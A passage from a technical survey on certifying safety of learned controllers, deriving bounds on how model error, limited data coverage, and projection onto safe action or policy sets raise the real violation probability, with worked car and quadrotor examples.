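The maximum ratio $\kappa$ is a crude measure because a state missing from the data makes it infinite, even if the policy enters that state in only one run in a million. Such visits can change the violation probability by at most one in a million, so Suwandi treats rare visits to unfamiliar states separately.

Suwandi's Theorem 4 measures training error by the KL divergence between whole runs of $\beta$ in the world and in the model. Call its upper limit $\eta$. It is in bits, meaning that the logarithm has base 2. Choose a number $c \ge 1$ and call a history and action poorly covered if $\pi$ produces them more than $c$ times as often as $\beta$ does. Let $\delta(c)$ be the probability that a real run of $\pi$ ever meets a poorly covered history and action. For every event that depends only on the first $H$ steps, including a violation,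 the probabilities in the world and in the model differ by at most

$$\delta(c) + \sqrt{\frac{(\ln 2)\,c\,\eta}{2}} .$$

The proof introduces a hybrid that uses the world's transition probabilities until the run reaches its first poorly covered history and action, and the model's from then on.

The world and the hybrid differ only in runs that reach the switch, so by the coupling argument the probability of any event differs between them by at most $\delta(c)$.

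The hybrid and the model differ only before the switch. Write $k_t(h,a)$ for the KL divergence between the world's and the model's next-step predictions after history $h$ and action $a$. Adding up the divergences over the steps before the switch gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{hybrid} \,\|\, \text{model}) \;\le \sum_{\text{well covered } t,h,a} d_t^\pi(h,a)\,k_t(h,a) \;\le\; c \sum_{t,h,a} d_t^\beta(h,a)\,k_t(h,a) \;\le\; c\,\eta .$$

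The middle step holds because no ratio before the switch exceeds $c$. Pinsker's inequality turns $c\eta$ into the square-root term, in which the factor $\ln 2$ converts bits to natural units. Adding the two differences completes the proof.

With $c = 10$, $\eta = 0.0002$ and $\delta(10) = 0.01$, the square root is about 0.026 and the bound about 0.036. A policy that violates the limit in 1 per cent of modelled runs therefore does so in at most 4.6 per cent of real ones. The theorem holds for every $c$, so we can choose the value that gives the smallest bound. Raising $c$ to 100 might lower $\delta$ to 0.001, but the square root would rise to 0.083 and the bound to 0.084.

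If $\kappa$ is finite, setting $c = \kappa$ makes $\delta(c)$ zero and leaves only the square-root term. This bound grows with $\sqrt{\kappa}$, whereas the total variation bound grows with $\kappa$. A coverage ratio of 100 therefore raises the previous section's KL bound from 0.01 to 0.1, but raises the step-by-step total variation bound from 0.1 to 10, which is vacuous.

Suwandi's ratios compare full histories and can be far larger than ratios that compare states. Jiang and Xie give the example of a machine with one state and two actions, where the data come from choosing actions at random. A policy that always takes the same action has a ratio of 2 over states and actions, but its ratio over histories doubles at every step and passes a million after 20 steps. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) also notes that the difference can be exponential. If both the world and the model depend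 only on the current state and action, the switching argument also works with the smaller ratios over states and actions at each step.

### Why neither term can go

Suwandi's Proposition 3 shows with two small examples that both terms are necessary. They concern rewards, but the numbers carry over to violations.

In one example, the behaviour policy always takes a safe action, and the deployed policy takes an untested one with probability $q$. The untested action always causes a violation in the world and never in the model. The training error $\eta$ is 0 because the data contain only the safe action, but the real violation probability is $q$ and the modelled one is 0. The whole difference comes from $\delta(c)$, which equals $q$ for every $c$.

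The square root is necessary even when the data cover everything. Suppose a safe action leads to a violation with probability 0.5 in both the world and the model, while a risky action does so with probability 0.55 in the world and 0.45 in the model. The drivers take the risky action 1 per cent of the time, so $\kappa = 100$ and $\eta \approx 0.00029$ bits. For the policy that always takes the risky action, the violation probabilities in the world and the model differ by 0.1, and the theorem's bound on this difference is 0.1002. An optimiser that minimises the violation probability in the model chooses this policy, which raises the real probability by 0.05 compared with the safe action.

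### One environment or a mixture of many

The theorem compares the model with a probability distribution over runs, which Suwandi calls the reference law. This distribution need not describe the actual machine. In general it is a Bayesian mixture, in which one of several candidate environments is drawn at random according to prior weights and the whole run takes place in that environment. The mixture equals the true environment only when there is a single candidate, as the examples so far assume.

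If 99 per cent of the cars in a fleet have the ordinary engine and 1 per cent have a stronger one, the theorem bounds the violation probability for a car drawn at random. If that probability is 1 per cent, the cars with the stronger engine could violate the limit in every run. In general, a violation probability of $p$ in the mixture guarantees only that the violation probability for a candidate with prior weight $w$ is at most $p/w$.

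The effects of rare environments and rare actions can also multiply. Suwandi gives an example in which an environment of weight $w$ becomes identifiable during the run, after the policy has taken an action that $\beta$ takes with probability $\epsilon$. The multiplier on the training error is then $1/(w\epsilon)$, or 10,000 if $w$ and $\epsilon$ are both 1 per cent. The factor $1/w$ disappears if nothing in the run distinguishes the candidate environments before the prediction is made.

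### Certifying partway through a run

A controller may need a new certificate in the middle of a run, for example after a warning light comes on. A small error averaged over whole runs gives little assurance at that point. Suwandi proves that after a history with probability $p$ under the behaviour policy, the KL divergence of the continuation can be as large as $\eta/p$.

Suppose the warning light comes on in one run in 1,000. In the world, the same event always follows the light, but the model gives that event a probability of only 0.5. The divergence is 1 bit after the light comes on, but only 0.001 bits over whole runs. As the light becomes rarer, $\eta$ tends to 0, while the error after the light comes on stays at 0.5.

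The square-root term therefore grows with $1/\sqrt{p}$. In the numerical example with $c = 10$ and $\eta = 0.0002$, it rises from 0.026 to 0.26 after a history of probability 0.01. There is no guarantee for a history that never occurs in training.

Rare histories cannot all be this bad at once. If no history in a collection continues another, the probability-weighted sum of their divergences is at most $\eta$. A controller can therefore request one certificate per run, at a time that depends on the history so far, and share the error allowance among all the histories where it might make the request. It cannot reuse the same allowance for a second certificate later in the run. Suwandi needs this conditional bound for agents that defer to a mentor when their prospects look poor.

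### Why optimisation finds optimistic errors

So far we have taken the deployed policy as given. In practice, an optimiser often chooses it because it performs well in the model, which tends to make coverage worse.

Suppose there are 100 candidate policies, each with a real violation probability of 10 per cent. The model predicts 10 per cent for 95 of them and 2 per cent for the other five. A random draw has a 5 per cent chance of picking one of those five, but an optimiser that minimises the modelled violation probability always picks one. The model's average error over all candidates is 0.4 percentage points, but its error for the chosen policy is 8 points. Pessimistic errors do not compensate, because the optimiser avoids the policies they affect.

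The effect is strongest where data are scarce, because little there corrects the model's errors. In Suwandi's Example 4, a policy chooses between two actions at each of $L$ steps. Every sequence of choices succeeds half the time except the one with all 0s, which succeeds with probability 1/4 in the world and 3/4 in the model. Random choices produce that sequence on average once in $2^L$ runs. For $L = 20$, the training error is less than a millionth of a bit, and 100,000 logged runs have only a 9 per cent chance of containing the sequence. A planner chooses it because it has the highest success probability in the model, and then fails three times in four in the world. The theorem still holds in this case. With $\kappa = 2^{20}$, it bounds the difference in success probability between model and world at 0.52, and the actual difference is 0.5.

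A model can also mislead a planner by being too pessimistic about an untested action. In Suwandi's Example 2, the behaviour policy always takes a safe action that succeeds half the time, and the model predicts this perfectly. Another action succeeds 90 per cent of the time, but the model predicts 10 per cent. The training error is 0, yet the planner keeps to the safe action and loses 0.4 in expected reward. This failure lowers performance but leaves the certificate for the safe action correct. If the safe action carries a risk, the planner may also miss a less dangerous alternative.

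*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if some policy has a higher return than another in the model but a lower return in the world. A small change to a policy's action probabilities produces such a pair if it improves the return in the model and reduces it in the world. The paper proves that if no small change to any policy does this, either the model's ranking of policies is identical to the true ranking or the model gives every policy the same value. Outside these two cases, an imperfect model is exploitable on any set that includes all small variations of some policy. Restricting the search to nearly optimal policies does not avoid the problem.

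The theorem does not say how serious the reversals are, so the paper also limits their size. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let the model error be at most $\varepsilon_m$ at every state and action. Reversals in which both the world and the model see a difference of more than $x$ are impossible as long as

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; \frac{(1+x) + \sqrt{(1-x)^2 + 4x/\varepsilon_m}}{2}.$$

With $\varepsilon_m = 0.001$ and $x = 1$, the longest safe effective horizon is about 33 steps. At $\gamma = 0.99$, reversals can reach 9.0 on a scale from 0 to 100, the same figure that Lobel and Parr's overlap bound gives for the error in a single policy's value. This guarantee requires a limit on the error everywhere, including where there are no data.

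Coverage can be enough when the list of candidate policies is short. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, every policy on the list has a ratio of at most $\kappa$, and every suboptimal one falls short of the best by at least $\Delta$. Suwandi shows that exact planning in the model then finds an optimal policy whenever the training error $\eta$ is below $\Delta^2/(2\kappa\ln 2)$. For $\Delta = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 100$, the error must be below 0.00007 bits.

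*WoVR* (2026) describes the same problem in robots that learn inside a video-generating world model. Over long imagined runs, prediction errors build up until the video shows a success where the real robot would fail, and training then pushes the policy towards those false successes. *WoVR* starts some imagined runs close to decisive moments, especially near states where the current policy fails, so that fewer errors build up beforehand. For methods that plan while the machine is running, Wang and colleagues observe that the planner's search determines which parts of the model matter most, so a test on randomly chosen actions can miss those parts.

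### Collecting data with the learned policy

The most direct remedy is to run the learned policy in the world and add the results to the training data. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show what this gains. They first analyse the usual procedure of collecting data once, fitting a model and optimising a policy $\hat\pi$ inside it. Let $J$ be the expected discounted cost, $C$ the range of possible costs per step and $\bar\varepsilon$ the average total variation error on the training data. Compared with any other policy $\pi'$,

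$$J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi') + e + (\kappa_{\hat\pi} + \kappa_{\pi'})\,\frac{\gamma C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\bar\varepsilon ,$$

where $e$ is the amount by which the optimiser falls short of $\pi'$ in the model. The ratios here compare discounted visits with the training data.

The ratio $\kappa_{\pi'}$ is unavoidable, since nobody can expect to match a policy that spends its time where there are no data. Ross and Bagnell regard $\kappa_{\hat\pi}$ as the main weakness of the procedure. It depends on a policy that does not exist when the data are collected, and optimisation tends to make it large. (Pessimistic offline methods avoid $\kappa_{\hat\pi}$ by penalising policies that leave the data.)

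In each round, the algorithm collects half of its new data from a fixed exploration distribution, such as an expert's runs, and half from the current policy. It then refits the model to all the data collected so far and optimises a new policy. Because the current policy supplies half of its round's data, its ratio to those data is at most 2. The factor $\kappa_{\hat\pi}$ disappears from the bound, and only the ratio of the comparison policy remains.

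Each policy comes from a model fitted before that policy's data were collected. Ross and Bagnell handle this problem with a no-regret learning algorithm, whose average error over many rounds approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. Their guarantee therefore applies to the best policy in the sequence, or to one drawn from it at random. It does not ensure that every policy in the sequence performs well, let alone safely. The guarantee also requires that some model in the chosen class fit the combined data.

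They tested the algorithm on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls. They compared it with the one-off procedure on two hovering tasks, using three sources of exploration data. In each task, the one-off procedure learned to hover well with only one of the three sources, while the iterative algorithm succeeded with all three and eventually outperformed the expert controller. An older method that used expert data only in the first round improved at first and then stalled, which supports continuing to collect exploration data.

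Suwandi gives the corresponding result for whole runs. If the deployed policy controls a share $g$ of the training runs from beginning to end, then $\kappa \le 1/g$. If it controls half of the runs and $\eta = 0.0002$, the bound on the difference in violation probability falls to 0.012, with no additional $\delta$ term. The training error $\eta$ must be this small on the new mixture of data, which may be harder to predict. The policy must also control entire runs, because if a coin toss at every step decides which policy acts, the ratio over histories can still reach $2^H$.

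This remedy involves unsafe trials. During training, Ross and Bagnell stopped any simulated flight that strayed too far from hovering, and they noted that a real helicopter would have to recover from such an event. In the car whose engine responds more strongly above 0.85, the certified policy breaks the limit on the first step in 30 per cent of runs. Ten trial runs therefore have a 97 per cent chance of revealing the problem, but each violation would happen on a real road.

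Avoiding these trials can greatly increase the amount of data needed. Xiao and colleagues prove that if engineers fix the data-collecting policy in advance, finding a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best can require a number of runs proportional to $A^{\min(S-1,\,H)}/\epsilon^2$. This holds even for the best data-collecting policy, and starting from a good policy does not remove the exponential growth. Methods that adapt their exploration to what they have found need only polynomially many runs.

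Current systems often run trials of the latest policy to collect data on the states it visits. According to *Physical AI* (2026), the robot-learning method DayDreamer keeps updating its world model with data from the latest policy running on physical robots. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes World-VLA-Loop, which feeds the updated policy's runs back into a video model because a fixed simulator fails most often on states that a changed policy visits.

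Using the new policy in a smaller share of runs reduces the danger but weakens the bound. Guaranteeing $\kappa \le 10$ by this method in a log of 10,000 runs requires the new policy to control 1,000 of them. If its real violation probability is 2 per cent, about 20 of those runs will contain a violation. The 1,000 runs could be used to estimate the violation probability without a model, so collecting them for the model makes most sense if they are also useful for later policies.

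## Errors from projecting an action or a policy onto a safe set

The bounds so far assume that the machine runs exactly the policy that engineers certified. Often it runs an approximation, because the certified policy includes a projection that can be slow or impossible to compute exactly. A projection replaces an unsafe action, or a policy too complicated to verify, with the nearest acceptable one.

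### Three operations called projection

An action projection moves a proposed action to the nearest safe one. For the car, an acceleration is safe if the next speed cannot exceed 1, which requires $v + 0.1a + 0.01 \le 1$. At speed 0.9, the projection reduces a proposed acceleration of 1.0 to 0.9 and leaves one of 0.5 unchanged. The car can always continue safely afterwards, because slight braking keeps any speed up to 1 within the limit.

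A policy projection replaces a whole policy with the nearest member of a class that a verifier can handle. Neural networks are usually outside that class. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020) report in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* that state-of-the-art tools could not verify a single network from their benchmarks within half an hour. An algorithm that needs a new proof after every few updates has to use a simpler policy, such as one that is linear within each of a few regions.

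Engineers also project the state when they drop variables to simplify a model. A drone's movement depends on its tilt, but engineers may leave tilt out of a route-planning model and assume that the drone always tilts as commanded.

### Projecting actions during training

Let $C(s)$ be the set of safe actions in state $s$. The projection of a proposed action $a$ is

$$\Pi_s(a) = \arg\min_{a' \in C(s)} \|a' - a\|^2 .$$

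If $C(s)$ is closed, convex and nonempty, it contains exactly one nearest action. As long as the computer finds that action and $C(s)$ is correct, every action the machine carries out is safe, even during training.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of combining this projection with learning. The first treats the projection as part of the environment. If the policy proposes 1.0 and the car accelerates at 0.9, the algorithm learns from the result as if 1.0 had caused it. The second makes the projection the last layer of the policy, so the algorithm differentiates through it.

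The best achievable return is provably the same in both designs. For algorithms such as A2C, which use a randomised policy and estimate only state values, the training updates are also identical. The designs differ for deterministic policies, because these learn from estimated action values.

The difference comes from what Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. At speed 0.9, proposals of 0.95 and 1.0 both become 0.9, so they have the same consequences. If the projection is part of the environment, a perfect value estimate is flat between 0.95 and 1.0 and provides no gradient for changing the proposal. If the projection is part of the policy, its derivative is exactly zero in that range, so learning stops. (With several controls, only the gradient component perpendicular to the boundary of the safe set disappears.) A learned value estimate is rarely completely flat, so aliasing hinders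 learning less when the projection is part of the environment.

The experiments support this analysis. With TD3, an algorithm for deterministic policies, the environment design achieved clearly higher returns on three of four tasks, and the two designs were close on the fourth. Penalising the distance between the proposed and the projected action largely solved the problem. The researchers tried two such penalties for the policy design, and on every task at least one made it match or outperform the environment design, which had its own penalty. However, differentiating through the projection took 3 to 12 times as much computation.

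In both designs the projection has to remain in place after training, since the underlying policy may still propose unsafe actions.

### Projecting policies onto programs: PROPEL

*Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019) introduced PROPEL, a method for learning policies that are short programs. One of these programs controls the accelerator of a simulated racing car by choosing between two standard feedback controllers based on the car's position on the track. The if-then branches in such programs make them difficult to improve by gradient steps.

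PROPEL therefore adds the output of a neural network to that of the program to get the action. It improves the network by gradient steps while holding the program fixed, then projects the combined policy back onto the class of programs by imitation. For the projection, it runs the combined policy, records its actions and searches for a program that reproduces them. It then runs that program, records what the combined policy would have done in the states the program reached, and searches again using all the data. Taking a gradient step in a large space and then projecting back onto the permitted part is a form of mirror descent, a general optimisation method.

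PROPEL makes policies easier to verify but does not check that they are safe. Verma and colleagues trained policies on five racing tracks, with 25 random seeds per track. PROPEL's programs crashed for 4 to 16 per cent of the seeds, depending on the track, compared with 24 to 92 per cent for neural policies trained with the standard algorithm DDPG. The hand-written controller that PROPEL started from never crashed, but on one track it took more than three times as long per lap as the learned program.

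### Adding a proof to every projection: REVEL

REVEL, the method of Anderson, Verma and colleagues, adds formal verification to this cycle. It requires known worst-case dynamics $P^\#(s,a)$, a set that contains every possible next state. For the car, this is the interval from $v+0.1a-0.01$ to $v+0.1a+0.01$.

Each backup policy $g$ comes with an invariant $\varphi$, a set of states that includes all starting states and no unsafe ones, and that the machine can never leave while $g$ controls it. A neural network $f$ controls the machine whenever its action is certain to keep the state inside $\varphi$:

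$$h(s) = \begin{cases} f(s) & \text{if } P^\#(s, f(s)) \subseteq \varphi, \\ g(s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the backup policy steers the car towards speed 0.8 with $a = -2(v-0.8)$. The next speed is then at most 0.97 from any speed up to 1, so the set of speeds up to 1 is invariant under this policy. If the network outputs an acceleration of 1.0 at speed 0.9, the next speed could be 1.01, so the backup policy takes over and brakes at 0.2, although an acceleration of 0.9 would also have been safe. A cautious backup policy can therefore reduce performance a good deal, which is why REVEL keeps improving it.

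Each round begins by training a network to imitate the verified backup policy, which lifts that policy into the larger class. Gradient steps then update the network. Neither step can make $h$ unsafe, because the safety of $h$ depends only on $g$ and $\varphi$.

The projection step searches for a new piecewise linear backup policy close to $h$. It splits one region of the state space in two and fits a linear policy in each half by imitation. After every gradient step, it moves the coefficients back into a box in which the verifier has proved every policy safe. It keeps the new policy if it is closer to $h$ than the best one so far. Finally, it computes a new invariant.

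### What projection error costs in REVEL

Let $g_t^*$ be the exact projection in round $t$ and $g_t$ the policy that the search finds. REVEL's projection error $\epsilon$ is an upper bound on $\|g_t - g_t^*\|$, a distance between policies considered as functions. It does not measure how far the projection moves the policy, so $\epsilon = 0$ if the search finds the nearest piecewise linear policy exactly, even if that policy is very different from the network.

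Over $T$ rounds, the regret bound is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(g_t)\Big] - J(g^*) = O\Big(\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{T} + \epsilon} + b + L_J\,\zeta\Big).$$

$J$ is the expected discounted cost and $g^*$ is the best policy in the verifiable class, so the left-hand side is the average extra cost of REVEL's backup policies relative to $g^*$. On the right, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gradient estimates and $b$ is their bias from sampling. The last term contains the probability $\zeta$ that the backup policy takes over and a constant $L_J$ that bounds how quickly the gradient of $J$ can change. Whenever the backup policy acts, the network's proposal has no effect, so the algorithm learns nothing about that proposal.

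The square root comes from the choice of the learning rate $\eta$. Apart from constants and the bias terms, the proof bounds the regret by

$$\frac{1/T + \epsilon}{\eta} + \eta\,\sigma^2 .$$

Small steps make each projection error large relative to that round's progress, while large steps amplify gradient noise. Setting $\eta = \sqrt{1/T+\epsilon}\,/\,\sigma$ balances these two effects. For $\sigma = 1$ and $T = 100$, the square-root term is 0.1 if the projection is exact and 0.14 if $\epsilon = 0.01$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the term stays above 0.1 no matter how many rounds are run.

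PROPEL's regret bound has the same form without the $\zeta$ term. For a projection based on $M$ imitation runs of $H$ steps, Verma and colleagues replace $\epsilon$ with a quantity of order $H/M + \sqrt{\log(T/\delta)/M}$, where $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The second term dominates for large $M$, and the regret bound contains its square root, so halving its contribution to the bound takes about sixteen times as many runs.

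Both theorems assume that $J$ is a convex function of the policy, which is generally false in reinforcement learning. REVEL's proof of the $\zeta$ term also has a gap, because it drops a covariance after bounding it only by a constant. The gap can be repaired, because the proof already requires the gradient terms to be at most $M_g$ in size, which makes the covariance at most $2M_g\zeta$. The last term is then still proportional to $\zeta$, but its constant depends on more than $L_J$.

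The projection error $\epsilon$ affects performance but does not appear in REVEL's safety guarantee, because the verifier checks the policy that the search finds. Suppose the exact projection for the car aims for a speed of 0.95. From any speed up to 1, the next speed is then at most 1, so the policy just passes. If the search finds only a policy that aims for 0.9, the car drives more slowly but is still safe. A policy that aims for 0.97 could reach 1.004, so the verifier would reject it.

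DDPG and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an algorithm designed for safe exploration, each violated the safety condition during training on eight of ten benchmarks. REVEL performed about as well as DDPG or better on seven. On four, it outperformed a version of itself that never updated the backup policy, two of them by a wide margin. The proofs took a lot of computation. On eight of the ten benchmarks, REVEL spent an average of 87 per cent of its time constructing backup policies.

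REVEL's guarantee is only as reliable as $P^\#$, the fixed worst-case model that the researchers wrote by hand for each benchmark. They name this fixed model as a limitation. SPICE, the 2022 method of Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, learns its model and projects individual actions with a quadratic program, so its guarantee also depends on the error in that model.

### When projection error makes violations more likely

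Projection error can make the final action unsafe if nothing checks it, for example when a solver stops early. If the exact projection at speed 0.9 is 0.9 and the solver returns 0.92, the car breaks the limit on the next step with probability 0.1. A solver that checks its answer avoids this danger. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, approximate the projection for a simulated racing car by testing 57 actions around the proposed one. Their search may miss the nearest safe action, but it accepts an action only if a backup policy could then keep the car on the track for the rest of a 15-step prediction.

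In some states no safe action exists, so the projection is undefined. A car heading for a wall may not have hit it yet but be too fast to stop. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, handle such states by minimising

$$\|a' - a\|^2 + \lambda\,\max\{Q(s,a') + m,\, 0\},$$

where $Q$ is the predicted peak harm after action $a'$, $m$ is a safety margin and $\lambda$ is a large weight. If every action is unsafe, the minimiser is close to the least harmful one. Its predicted harm exceeds the minimum by at most $d^2/\lambda$, where $d$ is the largest distance between two actions. For accelerations between −1 and 1 and $\lambda = 400$, this is 0.01. In one test, a simulated humanoid robot that received a strong push gave up its balance and fell away from a protected area.

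FAITH trains a network to approximate this minimisation, because solving it at every step would be slow for a robot with many joints. Zhang and colleagues state that their theorem about a perfect filter therefore does not guarantee the safety of the controller they deploy. In a walking task, the humanoid had a safety rate of 99.95 per cent and kept 97 per cent of its unfiltered return.

A network trained to imitate safe actions can still act unsafely. Cao and Borrelli's expert driver left the permitted region in 31 of 120 episodes, and a filter that projected its actions at runtime prevented every violation. When they trained a network to imitate the filtered expert and ran it without a filter, the network still left the region in 24 of 360 episodes.

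Cao and Borrelli's training method alternates an imitation step with several safety steps that pull the network's actions towards their projections. This reduced violations to 7 in 720 episodes. Their theorem shows that the actions approach the safe set, but only on the training states, and the racing task does not meet the theorem's conditions. The filter intervened on at most 7.5 per cent of the states in the safety steps, and most of the resulting change in the network's actions occurred in states that needed no correction. Further tests suggest that the improvement came mainly from the safer states that the network visited while collecting data. They still consider a runtime filter a sensible fallback.

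### The added violation probability

Let $\pi^*$ be the certified policy with exact projection and $\hat\pi$ the deployed one. The projection error $\varepsilon_p$ is an upper limit on their total variation distance in every state:

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(\hat\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\big) \le \varepsilon_p .$$

The coupling argument for model error works here too, except that both runs now take place in the same world and can separate only when their actions differ. At each step this happens with probability at most $\varepsilon_p$, so

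$$p_H(\hat\pi, P) \;\le\; p_H(\pi^*, P) + 1-(1-\varepsilon_p)^H \;\le\; p_H(\pi^*, P) + H\varepsilon_p .$$

A network that departs from the certified policy once in 1,000 steps can therefore add as much to the violation probability as a model error of 0.001. Keeping the addition to 1 percentage point over 100 steps requires $\varepsilon_p$ of about 0.0001. The bound is tight because every wrong action could cause a violation.

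If the certificate covers only runs in which a safe action always exists, we must also add the probability that $\pi^*$ ever reaches a state without one.

As with model error, the simpler bound $H\varepsilon_p$ requires only the average error over runs of either policy. An engineer can therefore measure it on runs of the certified policy before deploying the imitation.

### Continuous actions

For deterministic policies with continuous actions, $\varepsilon_p$ is usually 1, so even a nearly perfect imitation gets a vacuous bound. The model error is likewise usually 1 for a machine without noise. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that closeness in total variation is unattainable for such policies.

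When the world is noisy, the coupling argument can give a tighter bound if we compare the distributions of the next state instead of those of the action. For the solver that returns 0.92 instead of 0.9, the next-speed distributions are 0.1 apart, which equals the violation probability that the error causes.

Another solution is to leave a margin for action errors when certifying the policy. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) applies this to model predictive control (MPC), which replans a short sequence of actions at every step. Suppose the original controller keeps the machine in the safe operating region despite any disturbance of its actions up to a given size. A network that imitates the controller will do the same if its error stays within that size in every state, not just on average. For the car, an imitation error of at most 0.05 requires lowering the certified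 acceleration at speed 0.9 from 0.9 to 0.85.

A small average distance between actions on the expert's runs gives much less assurance. Simchowitz and colleagues construct problems in which any smooth, deterministic imitator has a deployed error that exceeds the best achievable error on the expert's data by a factor exponential in $H$. This happens even though the effects of disturbances die out, both under the expert and without control.

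The proof uses two systems that the expert's data cannot distinguish. Each system's expert keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. An imitator that does nothing would leave both systems stable but would imitate the expert badly, while one that copies the expert well destabilises at least one of them. The problem can be avoided with expert data that cover enough of the surrounding states, or with more complex policies, such as those that commit to several actions at a time. If the system is unstable, no method that learns only from expert runs avoids the exponential growth in general.

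### Dropping variables from the state

When engineers drop state variables, the policy can stay the same while the model becomes less accurate, so the resulting error counts as model error. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, 2026) bounds this error for systems in which the dropped variables affect the remaining ones but not the reverse. This simplification follows the known structure of the machine, whereas a learned state encoder learns from data what to discard.

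A quadrotor's tilt affects its position, for example, but its position does not affect its tilt. The simplified model contains only position and velocity, and the policy chooses the thrust and a tilt $\theta_t^*$, which the model assumes to take effect immediately. On the full quadrotor, a low-level controller moves the actual tilt $\theta_t$ towards this command. Let $e_t = \mathbb{E}\,|\theta_t - \theta_t^*|$ be the average tracking error, and suppose that

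$$e_t \le \alpha\, e_{t-1} + c\;\mathbb{E}\,|\theta_t^* - \theta_{t-1}^*|, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1 .$$

The controller thus removes part of the old error at every step, while each change of command adds some new error. If the expected changes of command add up to at most $D$ over the run, summing this inequality gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} e_t \le \frac{e_0 + cD}{1-\alpha} .$$

Now suppose that changing the tilt by one unit shifts the distribution of the next position and velocity by at most $L$ in total variation. A run of the full quadrotor then separates from the simplified model at step $t$ with probability at most $Le_t$. If the violation probability in the simplified model is at most $\delta$, the coupling argument gives

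$$\Pr(\text{safe for } H \text{ steps}) \;\ge\; 1 - \delta - \frac{L\,(e_0 + cD)}{1-\alpha} .$$

This is the theorem of Rabiei and colleagues. Their proof bounds the largest mismatch over all states and commands by an average tracking error, a step that is not valid in general. The coupling argument needs only the average mismatch over runs of the full system.

Suppose $\delta = 0.02$, $L = 0.01$ per degree and $e_0 = 0$, and the commanded tilt changes by a total of $D = 10$ degrees. If the controller closes 80 per cent of the gap at each step, then $\alpha = c = 0.2$ and the quadrotor is safe with probability at least 95.5 per cent. If it closes only 20 per cent, this lower bound falls to 58 per cent. The horizon does not appear in the formula, but $D$ grows with every step if the policy keeps changing its command.

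The researchers tested a policy on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly to a point on the edge of its safe region. They varied the controller's damping and its natural frequency, a measure of how fast it responds, which ranged from 2 to 12 radians per second. They simulated 100 flights for each combination. Violations occurred only when the frequency was 5 or below and the damping was weak, which is also where the tracking error was highest.

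These results support the predicted trend, but they do not test the formula. The simulated equations of motion contain no noise, so any difference in tilt gives a total variation distance of 1, and no finite $L$ exists. Even for the combinations with no violations in 100 flights, the data are compatible with a violation probability of almost 3 per cent.

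## A combined bound and a worked example

The last three sections each changed one thing and held the rest fixed, but a deployed machine usually differs from what its certificate assumes in several ways at once. Its policy $\hat\pi$ only approximates the certified policy $\pi^*$, the world $P$ differs from the model $\hat P$, and some runs reach states where the model's error is unknown. A single coupling can account for all three differences.

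Let the trusted region $G$ be the set of state-action pairs for which engineers can guarantee a model error of at most $\varepsilon_m$. A run leaves $G$ at the first step where its state and action form a pair outside $G$. Let $q_H(G)$ be the probability, for $\pi^*$ in the model, that a run violates the limit or leaves $G$ within $H$ steps. If the two policies are within $\varepsilon_p$ of each other in total variation in every state, then

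$$p_H(\hat\pi, P) \;\le\; q_H(G) + 1 - \big[(1-\varepsilon_m)(1-\varepsilon_p)\big]^H \;\le\; q_H(G) + H(\varepsilon_m + \varepsilon_p).$$

### The proof

Start a modelled run of $\pi^*$ and a real run of $\hat\pi$ in the same state. While they remain together, each step has three parts:

1. Draw the two actions from the coupling that makes them differ as rarely as possible. They differ with probability at most $\varepsilon_p$.
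2. If the actions agree, check whether the state and action belong to $G$. If not, stop, because the modelled run has left $G$.
3. If they do belong to $G$, draw the two next states from the corresponding coupling. They differ with probability at most $\varepsilon_m$.

If the real run contains a violation, then the runs separated inside $G$, the modelled run left $G$, or the modelled run contains the same violation. The runs stay together at each step with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon_m)(1-\varepsilon_p)$, which limits the probability that they ever separate. The other two possibilities have a combined probability of at most $q_H(G)$. Adding this to the limit on the probability of separation gives the bound.

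The proof doesn't depend on what happens to the real run after a separation or an exit. It also doesn't depend on whether the deployed policy's wrong actions lie inside $G$, because $\varepsilon_p$ already accounts for them.

Every step here is standard. The closest published theorem comes from Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, a method for learning a policy from a fixed dataset. They alter the model so that any pair outside the trusted region leads to an absorbing state called HALT, where the machine receives the worst possible reward forever. If $V$ is a policy's expected discounted reward in the world and $\hat V_G$ its expected reward in the altered model, then

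$$V \;\ge\; \hat V_G - \frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathrm{TV}(\rho, \hat\rho) - \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon_m ,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value and $\hat\rho$ is the model's distribution over starting states. They also prove this by coupling. The theorem concerns rewards and has no term for projection error, but Janner and colleagues have a lemma that adds a policy difference to the model error at each step in the same way. Anderson and colleagues combine model error, a change of policy and projection error in one theorem about SPICE, but that theorem limits lost reward and not the probability of a violation.

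### Counting an exit as a violation

Engineers can compute $q_H(G)$ without running the real machine. They simulate $\pi^*$ in the model and check each state and action against $G$. When a run first leaves $G$, they stop it and count it as unsafe.

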